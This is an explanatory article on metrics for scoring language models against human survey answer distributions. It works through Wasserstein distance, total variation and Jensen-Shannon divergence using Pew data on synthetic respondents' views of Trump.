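# Distributional metrics for comparing model outputs with human response distributions

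## What is compared when a model is scored against a survey?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned from existing text. Researchers often give these models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and compare the output with people's answers, either to learn whose views a chatbot's answers resemble or to see whether a model could stand in for human respondents. The comparison usually produces a number, calculated with a formula called a distributional metric. The formula measures how far apart two distributions are: people's answers over the options of a question, and the model's answers over the same options.

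In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a common template for this work, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys to nine language models. They compared the results with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. A survey question about gun rights has no answer key, unlike the questions in ordinary tests of language models, so the models are compared with the pattern of human answers.

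### The human response distribution

The human response distribution for a question is the share of respondents who chose each answer. If 530 out of 1,000 people choose "not at all well", that option has a share of 53%.

Pollsters usually weight these shares, because the people who answer a survey rarely match the population. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents have a college degree, in a country where only 40% of adults do. If 30 of the graduates and 10 of the others approve of some policy, the raw share is 40%. Half of the graduates approve and a quarter of the others do, so a pollster who counts graduates as 40% of the total gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%. In general, each respondent has a weight, the weights sum to 1, and an option's share is the sum of the weights of the people who chose it. The raw share is the case in which all the weights are equal.

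Pew Research Center (2026) uses "no answer" for online respondents who skip a question and for telephone respondents who refuse to answer or say they don't know. When a question offers "not sure" as an option, people who choose it count as having answered, and "no answer" covers only skips and refusals. The same uncertain person can therefore be counted in the distribution for one question but not for another.

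Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the distribution and compared refusal rates separately. This changes the human distribution little, since only about 1.5% of the human answers in their data were refusals. Excluding "not sure" answers can matter more. *Trump Loses Ground on Several Personal Traits as Approval Rating Slips* (Shepard, Kiley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50% of adults called naming government buildings after President Trump unacceptable, 21% called it acceptable only after his presidency, 9% called it acceptable while he is in office, and 19% were not sure. Without the unsure respondents, the "not acceptable" share rises from 50% to about 63%. Excluding them also changes the political make-up of the sample, because 28% of Republicans and Republican leaners were unsure, compared with only 9% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Two studies that treat "not sure"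 differently are therefore comparing models with different human distributions.

The target distribution also depends on whose answers are included. The same survey yields different distributions for all adults, Democrats, and Republicans. Where these groups disagree, no single set of model answers can match them all, so a score means little unless the population is specified.

### The model response distribution

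The model response distribution is the share or probability a model gives to each answer to the same question. Researchers obtain it in three ways.

One way to get a distribution of answers from a model is to read its token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters (A, B, C and so on) and rescaled them to sum to 1.

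Another method is repeated sampling, in which researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five answers per question.

The remaining way is to ask the model to state the distribution itself, for instance as 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 for four levels of trust in vaccines.

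Researchers can add up a model's individual answers, which is called emulation, or ask it directly for the population's shares, which is called estimation. As *CogGym* (2026) puts it, the two methods "probe distinct quantities", because repeated sampling measures how much a model's own answers vary, while a stated distribution is a prediction about people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) calls the results "simulated" and "verbalized" distributions. The choice of method can change a model's score.

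It also takes some work to give the model the same question that survey respondents got, because later questions can refer to earlier ones. Santurkar and colleagues gave their models one question at a time with no memory of the others, so they rewrote questions that relied on a previous one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's last answer.

### Answers with an order and answers without

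Many survey questions have ordinal options, meaning options with a natural order, such as those running from "very well" to "not at all well". Other questions have options with no natural order. Pew's question on religion has twelve options, including Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist, and Muslim does not lie between the other two, even if the questionnaire prints them in that order.

On an ordered scale, some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. If people answered "very well", a model that puts its probability on "fairly well" is off by one step, and a model that puts it on "not at all well" is off by three. To account for these distances, researchers convert the options to numbers, typically 1, 2, 3 and 4. This treats the steps as equal, though respondents may not see them that way.

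Many questions don't list their options in a simple order. If the options are "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", the neutral answer is printed last although it belongs in the middle, so Santurkar and colleagues number the three 1, 2 and 1.5. A Pew Research Center question asks who gains more from trade between the United States and China. "Both benefit equally" fits between the two countries, but "not sure", which 19% of adults answered, has no place in the order. Whoever scores the model has to decide whether to drop that answer, place it in the middle or treat the whole question as unordered. This problem doesn't arise with only two options, because there is only one way to be wrong.

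### Three questions about President Trump

The later calculations use a small set of real data from a September 2026 Pew Research Center study. In the study's main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. For the survey used here, Pew gave each of 4,981 human panelists an AI counterpart with the same background and applied survey weights to both groups, so the synthetic shares are a case of emulation.

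Both groups judged how well certain phrases describe Donald Trump. The figures are percentages.

| Phrase | Respondents | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | US adults | 9 | 17 | 20 | 53 |
| | Synthetic | 0 | 9 | 42 | 49 |
| Keeps his promises | US adults | 16 | 22 | 21 | 40 |
| | Synthetic | 5 | 48 | 44 | 3 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | US adults | 38 | 27 | 14 | 21 |
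| | Synthetic | 39 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the adult rows sum to 99 because of rounding, missing answers or both. The metrics require the shares on both sides of the comparison to sum to 100, so each share in those two rows must be divided by 0.99. The role-model row becomes 9.1, 17.2, 20.2 and 53.5, and the promises row becomes 16.2, 22.2, 21.2 and 40.4.

On the role-model question, the synthetic respondents, like people, mostly reject the description, and their most common answer is also "not at all well", at 49% against 53%. But they make the public look more united than it is. None of them picks "very well", and they choose the milder "not too well" about twice as often as people do.

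The match is worse on the promises question. Among adults, 61% give an answer unfavorable to Trump and 38% a favorable one, and four in ten choose the harshest option, "not at all well". The synthetic respondents split almost evenly, with 53% favorable and 47% unfavorable, and only 3% choose "not at all well". The two middle options account for 92% of the synthetic answers and 43% of the human ones.

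For "stands up for what he believes in", the synthetic poll's share for "very well" nearly matches the human poll's, 39% against 38%, and the synthetic poll correctly shows that a majority agrees. But no synthetic respondents disagreed, whereas 35% of adults did. Pew Research Center found at least one response option that nobody chose on 47% of the synthetic poll's questions and on none of the human poll's.

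These descriptions mix two properties of a distribution, its center and its spread. The center is a single answer that represents the group. It can be the mode (the most common answer, also called the modal answer), the median (the middle answer when all answers are sorted along the scale) or the mean (the average of the numbered answers). The spread is how widely the answers scatter. Variance, a common measure of spread, is the average squared gap between an answer and the mean. On a scale from 1 to 4, it ranges from 0, when everybody agrees, to 2.25, when half the people choose each end. The mean, median and variance all need ordered options. For unordered options, the mode still works as a center, and entropy, which depends only on how evenly the answers are divided among the options, can measure the spread.

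With "very well" as 1 and "not at all well" as 4, the three questions come out as follows.

| Phrase | Respondents | Mode | Median | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | US adults | 4 | 4 | 3.18 | 1.04 |
| | Synthetic | 4 | 3 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Keeps his promises | US adults | 4 | 3 | 2.86 | 1.25 |
| | Synthetic | 2 | 2 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | US adults | 1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.33 |
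| | Synthetic | 2 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.24 |

The variance of the synthetic responses is less than half that of the human responses on every question, and less than a fifth on the last. The two sets of responses have the same mode but different medians on the role-model question, and the same median but different modes on "stands up for what he believes in." Even a comparison limited to the center therefore has to specify whether it uses the mode or the median.

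### From many questions to one number

Most studies use more than three questions. They usually compute a score for each question, put the scores on a common scale (often 0 to 1, so that a question with five options counts no more than one with three) and take the unweighted average, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where s₁ is the score on the first question and n is the number of questions. Santurkar and colleagues average scores this way both across all their questions and within topics.

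Scoring each question before averaging keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling. The synthetic respondents are too negative about Trump as a role model and too positive about him on the other two questions. Pooling the answers to all three questions before comparing the model with people would partly cancel these errors.

An average still hides how a model's scores vary across questions. A model that scores 0.8 on every question has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on half of them and 0.6 on the rest, although a pollster would use the two very differently. Real models do succeed on different questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each of two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, had an average error within 5 percentage points, and only some questions appear on both lists.

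A plain average also weights every question equally, even though surveys cover some topics with many more questions than others. One series in the Pew study had people rate 13 national issues as problems. That series counts 13 times as much as a topic with a single question, so a model's strength or weakness on one question format can shift the overall score. Averaging within topics first, and then across topics, would give a different score from the same answers.

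These averages mean little without a definition of a close match on a single question. The synthetic answers on Trump as a role model have the right mode but too little spread. Whether they count as a close match depends on how the metric treats the order of the options, the options with no responses, and the most common option.

Chance may also explain part of a mismatch. Shepard and colleagues give a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for their full sample of 5,103 adults, so chance could easily explain the gap between 38% and 39%, but not the one between 40% and 3%. Chance also affects the model's shares when they come from sampled answers. With five answers, each share can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so they can't reproduce shares of 9, 17, 20 and 53%, no matter how good the model is.

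## How does Wasserstein distance score answers on an ordered scale?

Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, where each share moved is multiplied by the number of steps it travels along the answer scale. It is also called earth mover's distance, because the shares can be pictured as piles of earth being moved. Moving 10% of the answers one step, from "very well" to "fairly well", gives a distance of 0.1, while moving them three steps, to "not at all well", gives 0.3.

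### The transport problem

Call the human shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model's shares q₁, q₂ and so on. A transport plan is a table of amounts Tᵢⱼ, each giving the probability that moves from option i to option j. No amount can be negative, the amounts leaving option i must add up to pᵢ, and the amounts arriving at option j must add up to qⱼ. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two options, the cost of a plan is the sum of Tᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of options. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, defines the distance as the cost of the cheapest plan:

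W(p, q) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

A plan that takes the least work always exists, and *An Applied Primer on Optimal Transport for Measuring Dataset Distance* (2026) gives its usual name, the optimal transport plan. The measure's full name is 1-Wasserstein distance. The 1 means that work grows in proportion to distance rather than, say, to its square.

For the question about Trump as a role model, turning the adults' answers into the synthetic ones with the least total movement takes three shifts: 9.1 percentage points from "very well" to "fairly well", 17.3 points from "fairly well" to "not too well", and 4.5 points back from "not at all well" to "not too well". Together these move 30.9 points by one step each, so the distance is 0.31 steps.

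On a single ordered scale, the distance can be calculated without searching for the best plan. Among adults, 26.3% of the answers are on the favorable side of the boundary between "fairly well" and "not too well", compared with 9% of the synthetic answers. Any plan must therefore move at least 17.3 percentage points across that boundary, and each crossing counts as one step. The same reasoning applies at every other boundary, so the distance can't be smaller than the sum of these gaps. It equals that sum, because a plan that never moves probability across the same boundary in both directions achieves it.

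The share of answers at or before a given option is the cumulative share. With P for the human cumulative shares and Q for the model's, the distance on a four-option question is

W(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃|

The sum has no fourth term because both cumulative shares reach 1 at the last option. In general, the sum for K options has K − 1 terms, one for each boundary. The results for the three Trump questions are below, with the adult shares rescaled to sum to 1.

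| Phrase | Cumulative share | Up to "very well" | Up to "fairly well" | Up to "not too well" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | US adults | 0.091 | 0.263 | 0.465 | |
| | Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.510 | |
| | Gap | 0.091 | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| Keeps his promises | US adults | 0.162 | 0.384 | 0.596 | |
| | Synthetic | 0.050 | 0.530 | 0.970 | |
| | Gap | 0.112 | 0.146 | 0.374 | 0.63 |
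| Stands up for what he believes in | US adults | 0.380 | 0.650 | 0.790 | |
| | Synthetic | 0.390 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| | Gap | 0.010 | 0.350 | 0.210 | 0.57 |

More than half of the distance on the promises question comes from the last boundary, because so few synthetic respondents chose "not at all well".

The largest possible distance is K − 1 steps, reached when all the people choose one end of the scale and the model puts everything on the other. Dividing by K − 1 puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The Trump questions have three boundaries, so their distances become 0.10, 0.21 and 0.19. Each boundary splits the answers into two groups, and the divided distance is the model's error in the size of a group, averaged across the boundaries. On the role-model question, the average error is about 10 percentage points.

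### Means, medians and two-option questions

Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two means. On a four-option question, each answer equals 4 minus the number of boundaries above it, so the mean is 4 − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃). The difference in means is therefore the sum of the same three gaps with their signs kept. Gaps with opposite signs partly cancel in that sum, but not in the Wasserstein distance, which uses absolute values.

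On the role-model question, the adults' cumulative share is higher than the synthetic share at the first two boundaries and lower at the third. These opposite differences partly cancel in the means, which differ by 0.22, but they add up in the distance, which is 0.31. For "keeps his promises", the means differ by 0.41 and the distance is 0.63. The distance equals the difference in means when the cumulative curves don't cross. This happens for "stands up for what he believes in", where the synthetic cumulative share is higher at every boundary and both figures are 0.57.

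The Wasserstein distance can be much larger than the difference in means. Suppose half of the public answers "very well" and half "not at all well", while a model splits its answers evenly between the two middle options. If the options are scored 1 to 4, both means are 2.5, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 step because every answer has to move one step for the distributions to match.

If a model puts all its probability on a single answer, the only transport plan moves every person's answer to the model's answer, and the distance is the average number of steps between them. The median human answer minimizes this average. Moving the model's answer up by one option brings it one step closer to everyone above the old answer and one step further from everyone else, so this lowers the average only if more than half of the people are above the old answer.

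If a model always gives the same answer, its Wasserstein distance is lowest when that answer is the human median, even if another answer is more common. On the promises question, the most common human answer is "not at all well", with 40%, but a model that always gave it would be 1.14 steps from the public. A model that always answered "not too well", the median, would be 0.95 steps away, although only 21% of adults chose that option.

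With two options, there is only one boundary, so the distance is |P₁ − Q₁|, the difference between the two "yes" shares. This equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each option. If the "yes" shares differ by 10 points, the "no" shares also differ by 10 points, and half of the 20-point total is 10.

### From political science to language models

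Political scientists used the measure to study whether politicians share the views of the citizens they represent. Lupu and colleagues introduced it to the field in 2017, according to Hung. Earlier studies usually compared the average positions of the two groups or measured how much their distributions overlapped. Those methods can lose information about a distribution's shape and location, require arbitrary decisions about how to group the answers, and be hard to extend to several issues at once.

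The transport problem extends easily to several issues at once, because it only needs a distance between any two positions. Lupu and colleagues used it to compare citizens and politicians on seven issues together. They found that economic development was associated with a worse match between the two groups in this analysis, but not on a single scale. Hung suspects that sampling noise may have inflated the seven-issue result, because random differences between finite samples increase the distance, and do so more when there are many dimensions.

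Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA, their dataset of Pew questions, because a measure that ignores order can penalize a near miss as heavily as an answer at the far end of the scale. *WARP*, a method for selecting documents whose mix of opinions matches a population's, uses Wasserstein distance for the same reason.

The alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues turns the distance into a similarity, so that 1 means a perfect match:

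alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of options other than refusal. On the three Trump questions, Pew's synthetic respondents would have an alignment of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.81 with US adults, or 0.83 on average.

The 2023 study tested nine models that are now several generations old. Its main result was that each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the overall US public than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, further trained on human feedback, did worse than the older davinci model. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so it could not match a divided public. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group helped most of them modestly.

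Some of the scores seem at odds with the models' abilities. The smallest of the nine models, ada, had 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion for text-davinci-003. Yet ada had the highest alignment with all five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. It scored 0.822 with moderates, compared with 0.705 for text-davinci-003.

A calculation with the Trump questions suggests one possible explanation for ada's lead. A program that gave every option 25% regardless of the question would have an average alignment of 0.85, slightly better than the 0.83 of the synthetic respondents. It would do much worse on the role-model question (0.68 steps from the public instead of 0.31), but better on promises (0.36 instead of 0.63) and on standing up for beliefs (0.32 instead of 0.57). A weak model whose probabilities are nearly even can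 therefore score well without any knowledge of public opinion. This may not be why ada leads, but it means that an alignment of 0.8 is not strong evidence that a model knows public opinion.

### Are the steps equally large?

The answers coded 1, 2, 3 and 4 may not be equally far apart in meaning. Moving from "very well" to "fairly well" only softens a favorable opinion of Trump, while moving from "fairly well" to "not too well" changes a favorable opinion to an unfavorable one.

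The formula can handle unequal steps. It multiplies each gap between the cumulative shares by the width of its step, then divides the total by the length of the whole scale. If the middle step counts double, the options become 1, 2, 4 and 5. The distances on the 0-to-1 scale then change from 0.10 to 0.12 for the role-model question, from 0.21 to 0.19 for promises, and from 0.19 to 0.23 for beliefs. The synthetic respondents now do worst on beliefs instead of promises, because on beliefs they missed the 35% of adults who disagreed.

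A more basic problem arises when the options have no real order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) estimates that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are clearly ordinal. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top executive position. The options are having children early in her career, waiting until she is well established, and not having children at all. OpinionQA codes them 1, 2 and 3, so Wasserstein distance treats confusing the first with the last as twice as large an error as confusing the first with the second, which is hard to justify.

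Merzlyakova and colleagues keep these codes but also report Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order, and the plain average of the two measures. This lets readers check whether a result depends on the assumed order. Averaging doesn't fix the problem with the codes, because half of the average is still computed from them. Hung sets a stricter condition, that Wasserstein distance be used only when the distance between answers is substantively meaningful.

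### Where do "refused" and "not sure" go?

Merzlyakova and colleagues leave refusals out of the Wasserstein distance, as Santurkar and colleagues do, but include them in the Jensen-Shannon distance. Their two measures therefore differ in which answers they include as well as in how they treat order.

Leaving out "don't know" answers can hide a model's failure to reproduce them. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a comparison by the analyst G. Elliott Morris and the polling firm Verasight, in which about 3% of people answered "don't know" but the best model almost never did. A distance calculated only on the other answers would be the same if 30% of people had answered "don't know".

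When Pew asked about naming government buildings after Trump, 19% of adults weren't sure. A model that is never unsure but otherwise divides its answers exactly as the public does would get a perfect score if the researcher dropped "not sure". If the researcher instead placed "not sure" in the middle, with the people who would accept the naming only after Trump's presidency, the same model answers would have a distance of 0.14 steps, or 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale.

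The transport problem can also accommodate "not sure", because it doesn't require the options to lie on a line. A researcher could set the distance from "not sure" to every other answer at one step, or at half a step. But the researcher would have to justify that number, and the simple formula with cumulative shares would no longer apply.

Placing neutral answers on the scale makes more sense, but OpinionQA's codes (1 for "very good", 1.5 for "neither" and 2 for "very bad") don't quite fit the alignment formula. With three options, N − 1 is 2, but the ends of the scale are only 1 apart. If everybody answered "very good" and the model always answered "very bad", the formula as printed would give an alignment of 0.5 instead of 0.

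Merzlyakova and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest codes, which is the correct maximum distance. Of the 158 questions about gender that they took from OpinionQA, 84 have a neutral option coded 1.5. On these questions, dividing by 2 instead of 1 makes every error look half as large.

### Comparing questions with different numbers of options

Dividing by K − 1 is common. Research code from ISTI-CNR, an Italian computer science institute, does this and calls the result "normalized match distance". The division gives every question the same range, but it also makes an error of one option count for more on questions with fewer options. If all people choose one option and the model chooses the option next to it, the distance is 1 on a two-option question, 0.33 on a four-option question and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

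The Trump answers show how much this can matter. Suppose Pew had offered only "well" and "not well", and everybody had stayed on the same side. The distance would then depend only on the middle boundary. It would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 for the role-model question and from 0.19 to 0.35 for beliefs, but fall from 0.21 to 0.15 for promises, which would go from being the synthetic respondents' worst question to their best. An average over questions with different numbers of options therefore depends partly on how the pollster wrote the questions.

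The number of options also limits which scores can occur together. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories, using the alignment formula with N − 1. For a small Llama 3.2 model in Taiwan, it lists an alignment of 0.95 and, for English prompts, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.88, where 1 means that the two distributions have no answers in common.

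These two numbers can't come from the same answers to ordinary four-option questions. If the distributions barely overlap, most of the probability has to move at least one step, which is a third of the scale, so the alignment would have to be below 0.75. Either the questions had far more options or the two figures come from different questions. The second seems more likely, because Shankar and colleagues describe high alignment on non-religious questions and low overlap on religious ones.

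## How do Jensen-Shannon divergence and other measures that ignore order work?

When the options have no order, as in Pew's question about religion, there are no steps between them to count for Wasserstein distance. For such questions, researchers use measures that compare the model's share and the human share for each option separately, then add up the results. Many studies also use these measures on ordered scales.

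### Total variation distance

The simplest of these measures is total variation distance, which matches the Wasserstein distance on two-option questions but works for any number of options:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

On the question of whether Trump keeps his promises, the shares of adults and synthetic respondents giving each answer differ by 11, 26, 23 and 37 percentage points. These differences add up to about 97 points, and half of that is 0.49 as a proportion. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. To match the public, 49% of the synthetic answers would have to change, and the result is the same however far along the scale they would move.

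The measure can also be understood through a guessing game, described in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021). Someone tosses a coin to choose between the adults and the synthetic respondents, draws one answer from that group, and asks a player which group it came from. The best strategy is to name the group in which that answer is more common. This succeeds with probability (1 + TV) / 2, which is 50% when the two distributions are identical. The player would be right 74% of the time for promises, 68% for "stands up for what he believes in" and 61% for the role-model question.

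If the sum is not halved, it is called Manhattan distance and ranges from 0 to 2. Corander and colleagues call this unhalved sum "total variation distance", so the same answers can score 0.49 in one paper and 0.97 in another.

### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares shares by their ratio:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. On the promises question, the result is 1.32 bits with the adults as p and the synthetic respondents as q. Most of this comes from "not at all well", which 40% of adults but only 3% of synthetic respondents chose. Swapping p and q gives 0.80 bits, so the result depends on which group comes first.

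The Kullback-Leibler divergence for the role-model question is infinite because about 9% of adults answered "very well" and no synthetic respondents did, which puts a zero in the ratio's denominator. It would also be infinite if only one adult in a thousand had given that answer. Nearly half of the questions in Pew's synthetic poll had an option that no synthetic respondent chose, so the poll's average divergence from the public would be infinite too.

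Replacing each zero with a small number makes the result finite but arbitrary. The option "very well" adds 0.59 bits to the divergence if its synthetic share is set to 0.001, and 1.50 bits if it is set to 0.000001.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

For the role-model question, the midpoint shares are 4.5%, 13.1%, 31.1% and 51.3%. The synthetic share for "very well" is zero, so the midpoint share is half the human share. The ratio of the human share to the midpoint share is therefore 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The adults are 0.066 bits from the midpoint and the synthetic respondents are 0.101 bits from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, 0.084 bits, and it stays the same if the groups are swapped.

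The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 1 bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and reaches this maximum when the two groups have no answers in common. The limit exists because each group's share of an answer is divided by the midpoint share, which is the average of the two groups' shares. Since neither share can be negative, this ratio is at most 2. Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, presented a class of measures that stay finite in this way. Corander and colleagues trace the Jensen-Shannon divergence to a 1969 paper by Sibson, who called it the information radius.

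### Bits, nats and square roots

Many papers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Unlike the divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, three groups might answer a yes-or-no question, one with all "yes", one evenly split and one with all "no". The divergence between the two unanimous groups is 1 bit, but each is only 0.31 bits from the split group, which adds up to 0.62. With square roots, the distance between the unanimous groups is 1 and the sum of their distances to the split group is 1.12.

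Two choices of logarithm, with or without the root, give four possible figures for the same answers.

| Phrase | Total variation | Divergence, bits | Divergence, nats | Distance, base 2 | Distance, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.058 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Keeps his promises | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.156 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | 0.35 | 0.224 | 0.155 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

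Some papers subtract the measure from 1 to get a similarity. Depending on the version they use, the role-model answers would score anywhere from 0.71 to 0.94. The abbreviation "JSD" doesn't identify the version, because it means the divergence in Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, and the distance in Yang (2025), *Reward Model Perspectives*.

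For a single question, a reader can square the distance to get the divergence, or take the square root of the divergence to get the distance. This doesn't work for averages. Suppose one model has a divergence of 0.25 on every question, while another has 0 on half of them and 0.64 on the rest. The first has the lower average divergence, 0.25 against 0.32, but the second has the lower average distance, 0.40 against 0.50. The two papers could therefore rank the models differently even if they had used identical data.

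A paper's reported values sometimes don't match its formula. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) measures how far a model's answers to related questions lie from a central distribution. It gives the formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, without the square root, but reports the largest possible average as about 0.46 for two labels and 0.56 for three. In bits, that formula would give 0.31 and 0.46. The square root with natural logarithms gives 0.464 and 0.564, so the published values are probably Jensen-Shannon distances.

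Total variation distance can help to identify whether a Jensen-Shannon divergence is in bits or nats. Corander and colleagues prove that the divergence in bits is never larger than the total variation distance (in its halved form), so the divergence in nats is at most 0.693 times that distance. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares labels from people with labels from a group of models, and reports an average total variation distance of 0.49 and a divergence of 0.39. That divergence cannot be in nats, because it would then be at most 0.34. The study split its human labels into two halves and found a total variation distance of 0.45 between them, so the models were only slightly further from people than people were from each other.

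### Why two of the Trump questions tie

Promises and beliefs have almost the same Jensen-Shannon divergence, although their total variation distances are 0.49 and 0.35. Each option's contribution, rounded to three decimals, shows where the difference comes from.

| Answer | Promises, total variation | Promises, Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Beliefs, total variation | Beliefs, Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
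| Very well | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Fairly well | 0.129 | 0.035 | 0.170 | 0.049 |
| Not too well | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Not at all well | 0.187 | 0.138 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Total | 0.486 | 0.225 | 0.350 | 0.224 |

An option that only one side chooses adds half of that side's share to both the total variation distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Any other option adds less to the divergence than to the distance. On the beliefs question, the two options that only one side chose make up half of the total variation distance but 78% of the divergence.

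The guessing game explains why. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits is the average information that one answer gives about which group it came from. On the beliefs question, an unfavorable answer must have come from a person, because only people gave one. On the promises question, an answer of "not at all well" has a 93% probability of coming from a person. Total variation distance depends only on how often the best guess is right, so it gives no extra weight to certainty.

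A few answers in the empty options would change the divergence a great deal. If 6% of the synthetic respondents moved from "fairly well" to the two unfavorable answers on the beliefs question, split evenly between them, the total variation distance would fall from 0.35 to 0.29. The divergence would fall by almost half, from 0.224 to 0.118 bits. This sensitivity helps detect a model that leaves out a whole body of opinion, but it is less useful when the options are empty only because the researcher drew very few answers from the model.

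### Changing the order of the options

Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both sums with one term per option, so the order of the options doesn't affect them. If Pew had printed the four answers to the beliefs question in the order "very well", "not at all well", "fairly well", "not too well", and everyone had still given the same answers, the total variation distance would still be 0.35 and the divergence 0.224. But if a researcher numbered the answers in this printed order, the Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.57 to 0.35 steps.

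Ignoring order suits questions about religion or political party, where any numbering of the answers would be arbitrary. It also makes it easy to keep "don't know" in the comparison, because the answer needs no place on a scale. A model that never answers "don't know" loses points just as it would for omitting any other answer.

On an ordered scale, the same property hides differences between errors. For example, a public might be divided equally among the four answers about Trump, while two models never answer "very well". The first model moves that 25% to "fairly well", which only makes his supporters less enthusiastic. The second moves it to "not at all well", which turns his strongest supporters into his strongest critics. Both models have a total variation distance of 0.25 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.156 bits from the public. The Wasserstein distance is 0.25 steps for the first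 model and 0.75 for the second.

Yang studied seven reward models, programs that score a chatbot's possible answers during its training. The study used Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered opinions and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest, then converted both into an alignment score from 0 to 1. Scores from the two measures still aren't comparable, because the same role-model answers would have an alignment of 0.90 with Wasserstein distance and 0.71 with Jensen-Shannon distance.

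### From language puzzles to global opinion

Researchers used Jensen-Shannon distance to compare models with divided human judgments before they gave language models opinion surveys. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 human answers for each of 4,645 items from existing language tests. They chose many of the items because the original five annotators had split three to two. In most items, annotators judge whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short context. In the rest, they choose which of two events better explains how a story developed.

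One item describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and annotators judged the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators called it definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". In ChaosNLI-M, one of the dataset's three parts, the most common answer changed for 32% of the items. Other items stayed evenly divided, which suggests that some disagreement is real and doesn't go away with more annotators.

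Nie and colleagues then compared these shares with the probabilities of models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. On ChaosNLI-M, the models' Jensen-Shannon distances from the human distributions ranged from 0.306 to 0.317. Giving every answer the same probability did slightly better, at 0.302. A second group of 100 people was 0.07 away from the first. Models that picked the most common human answer more often were not consistently closer to the human distributions.

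The study also shows how much Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on near-zero probabilities. On the story items, one version of BERT and the uniform baseline had the same Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.32, but BERT's Kullback-Leibler divergence was 3.80, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. Presumably BERT gave almost no probability to answers that a fair number of people chose.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied Jensen-Shannon distance to international surveys. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they took the probabilities that one Anthropic chatbot assigned to the answer options and calculated their similarity to each country's answers as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. A country's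 score was its average similarity over the questions its people had answered.

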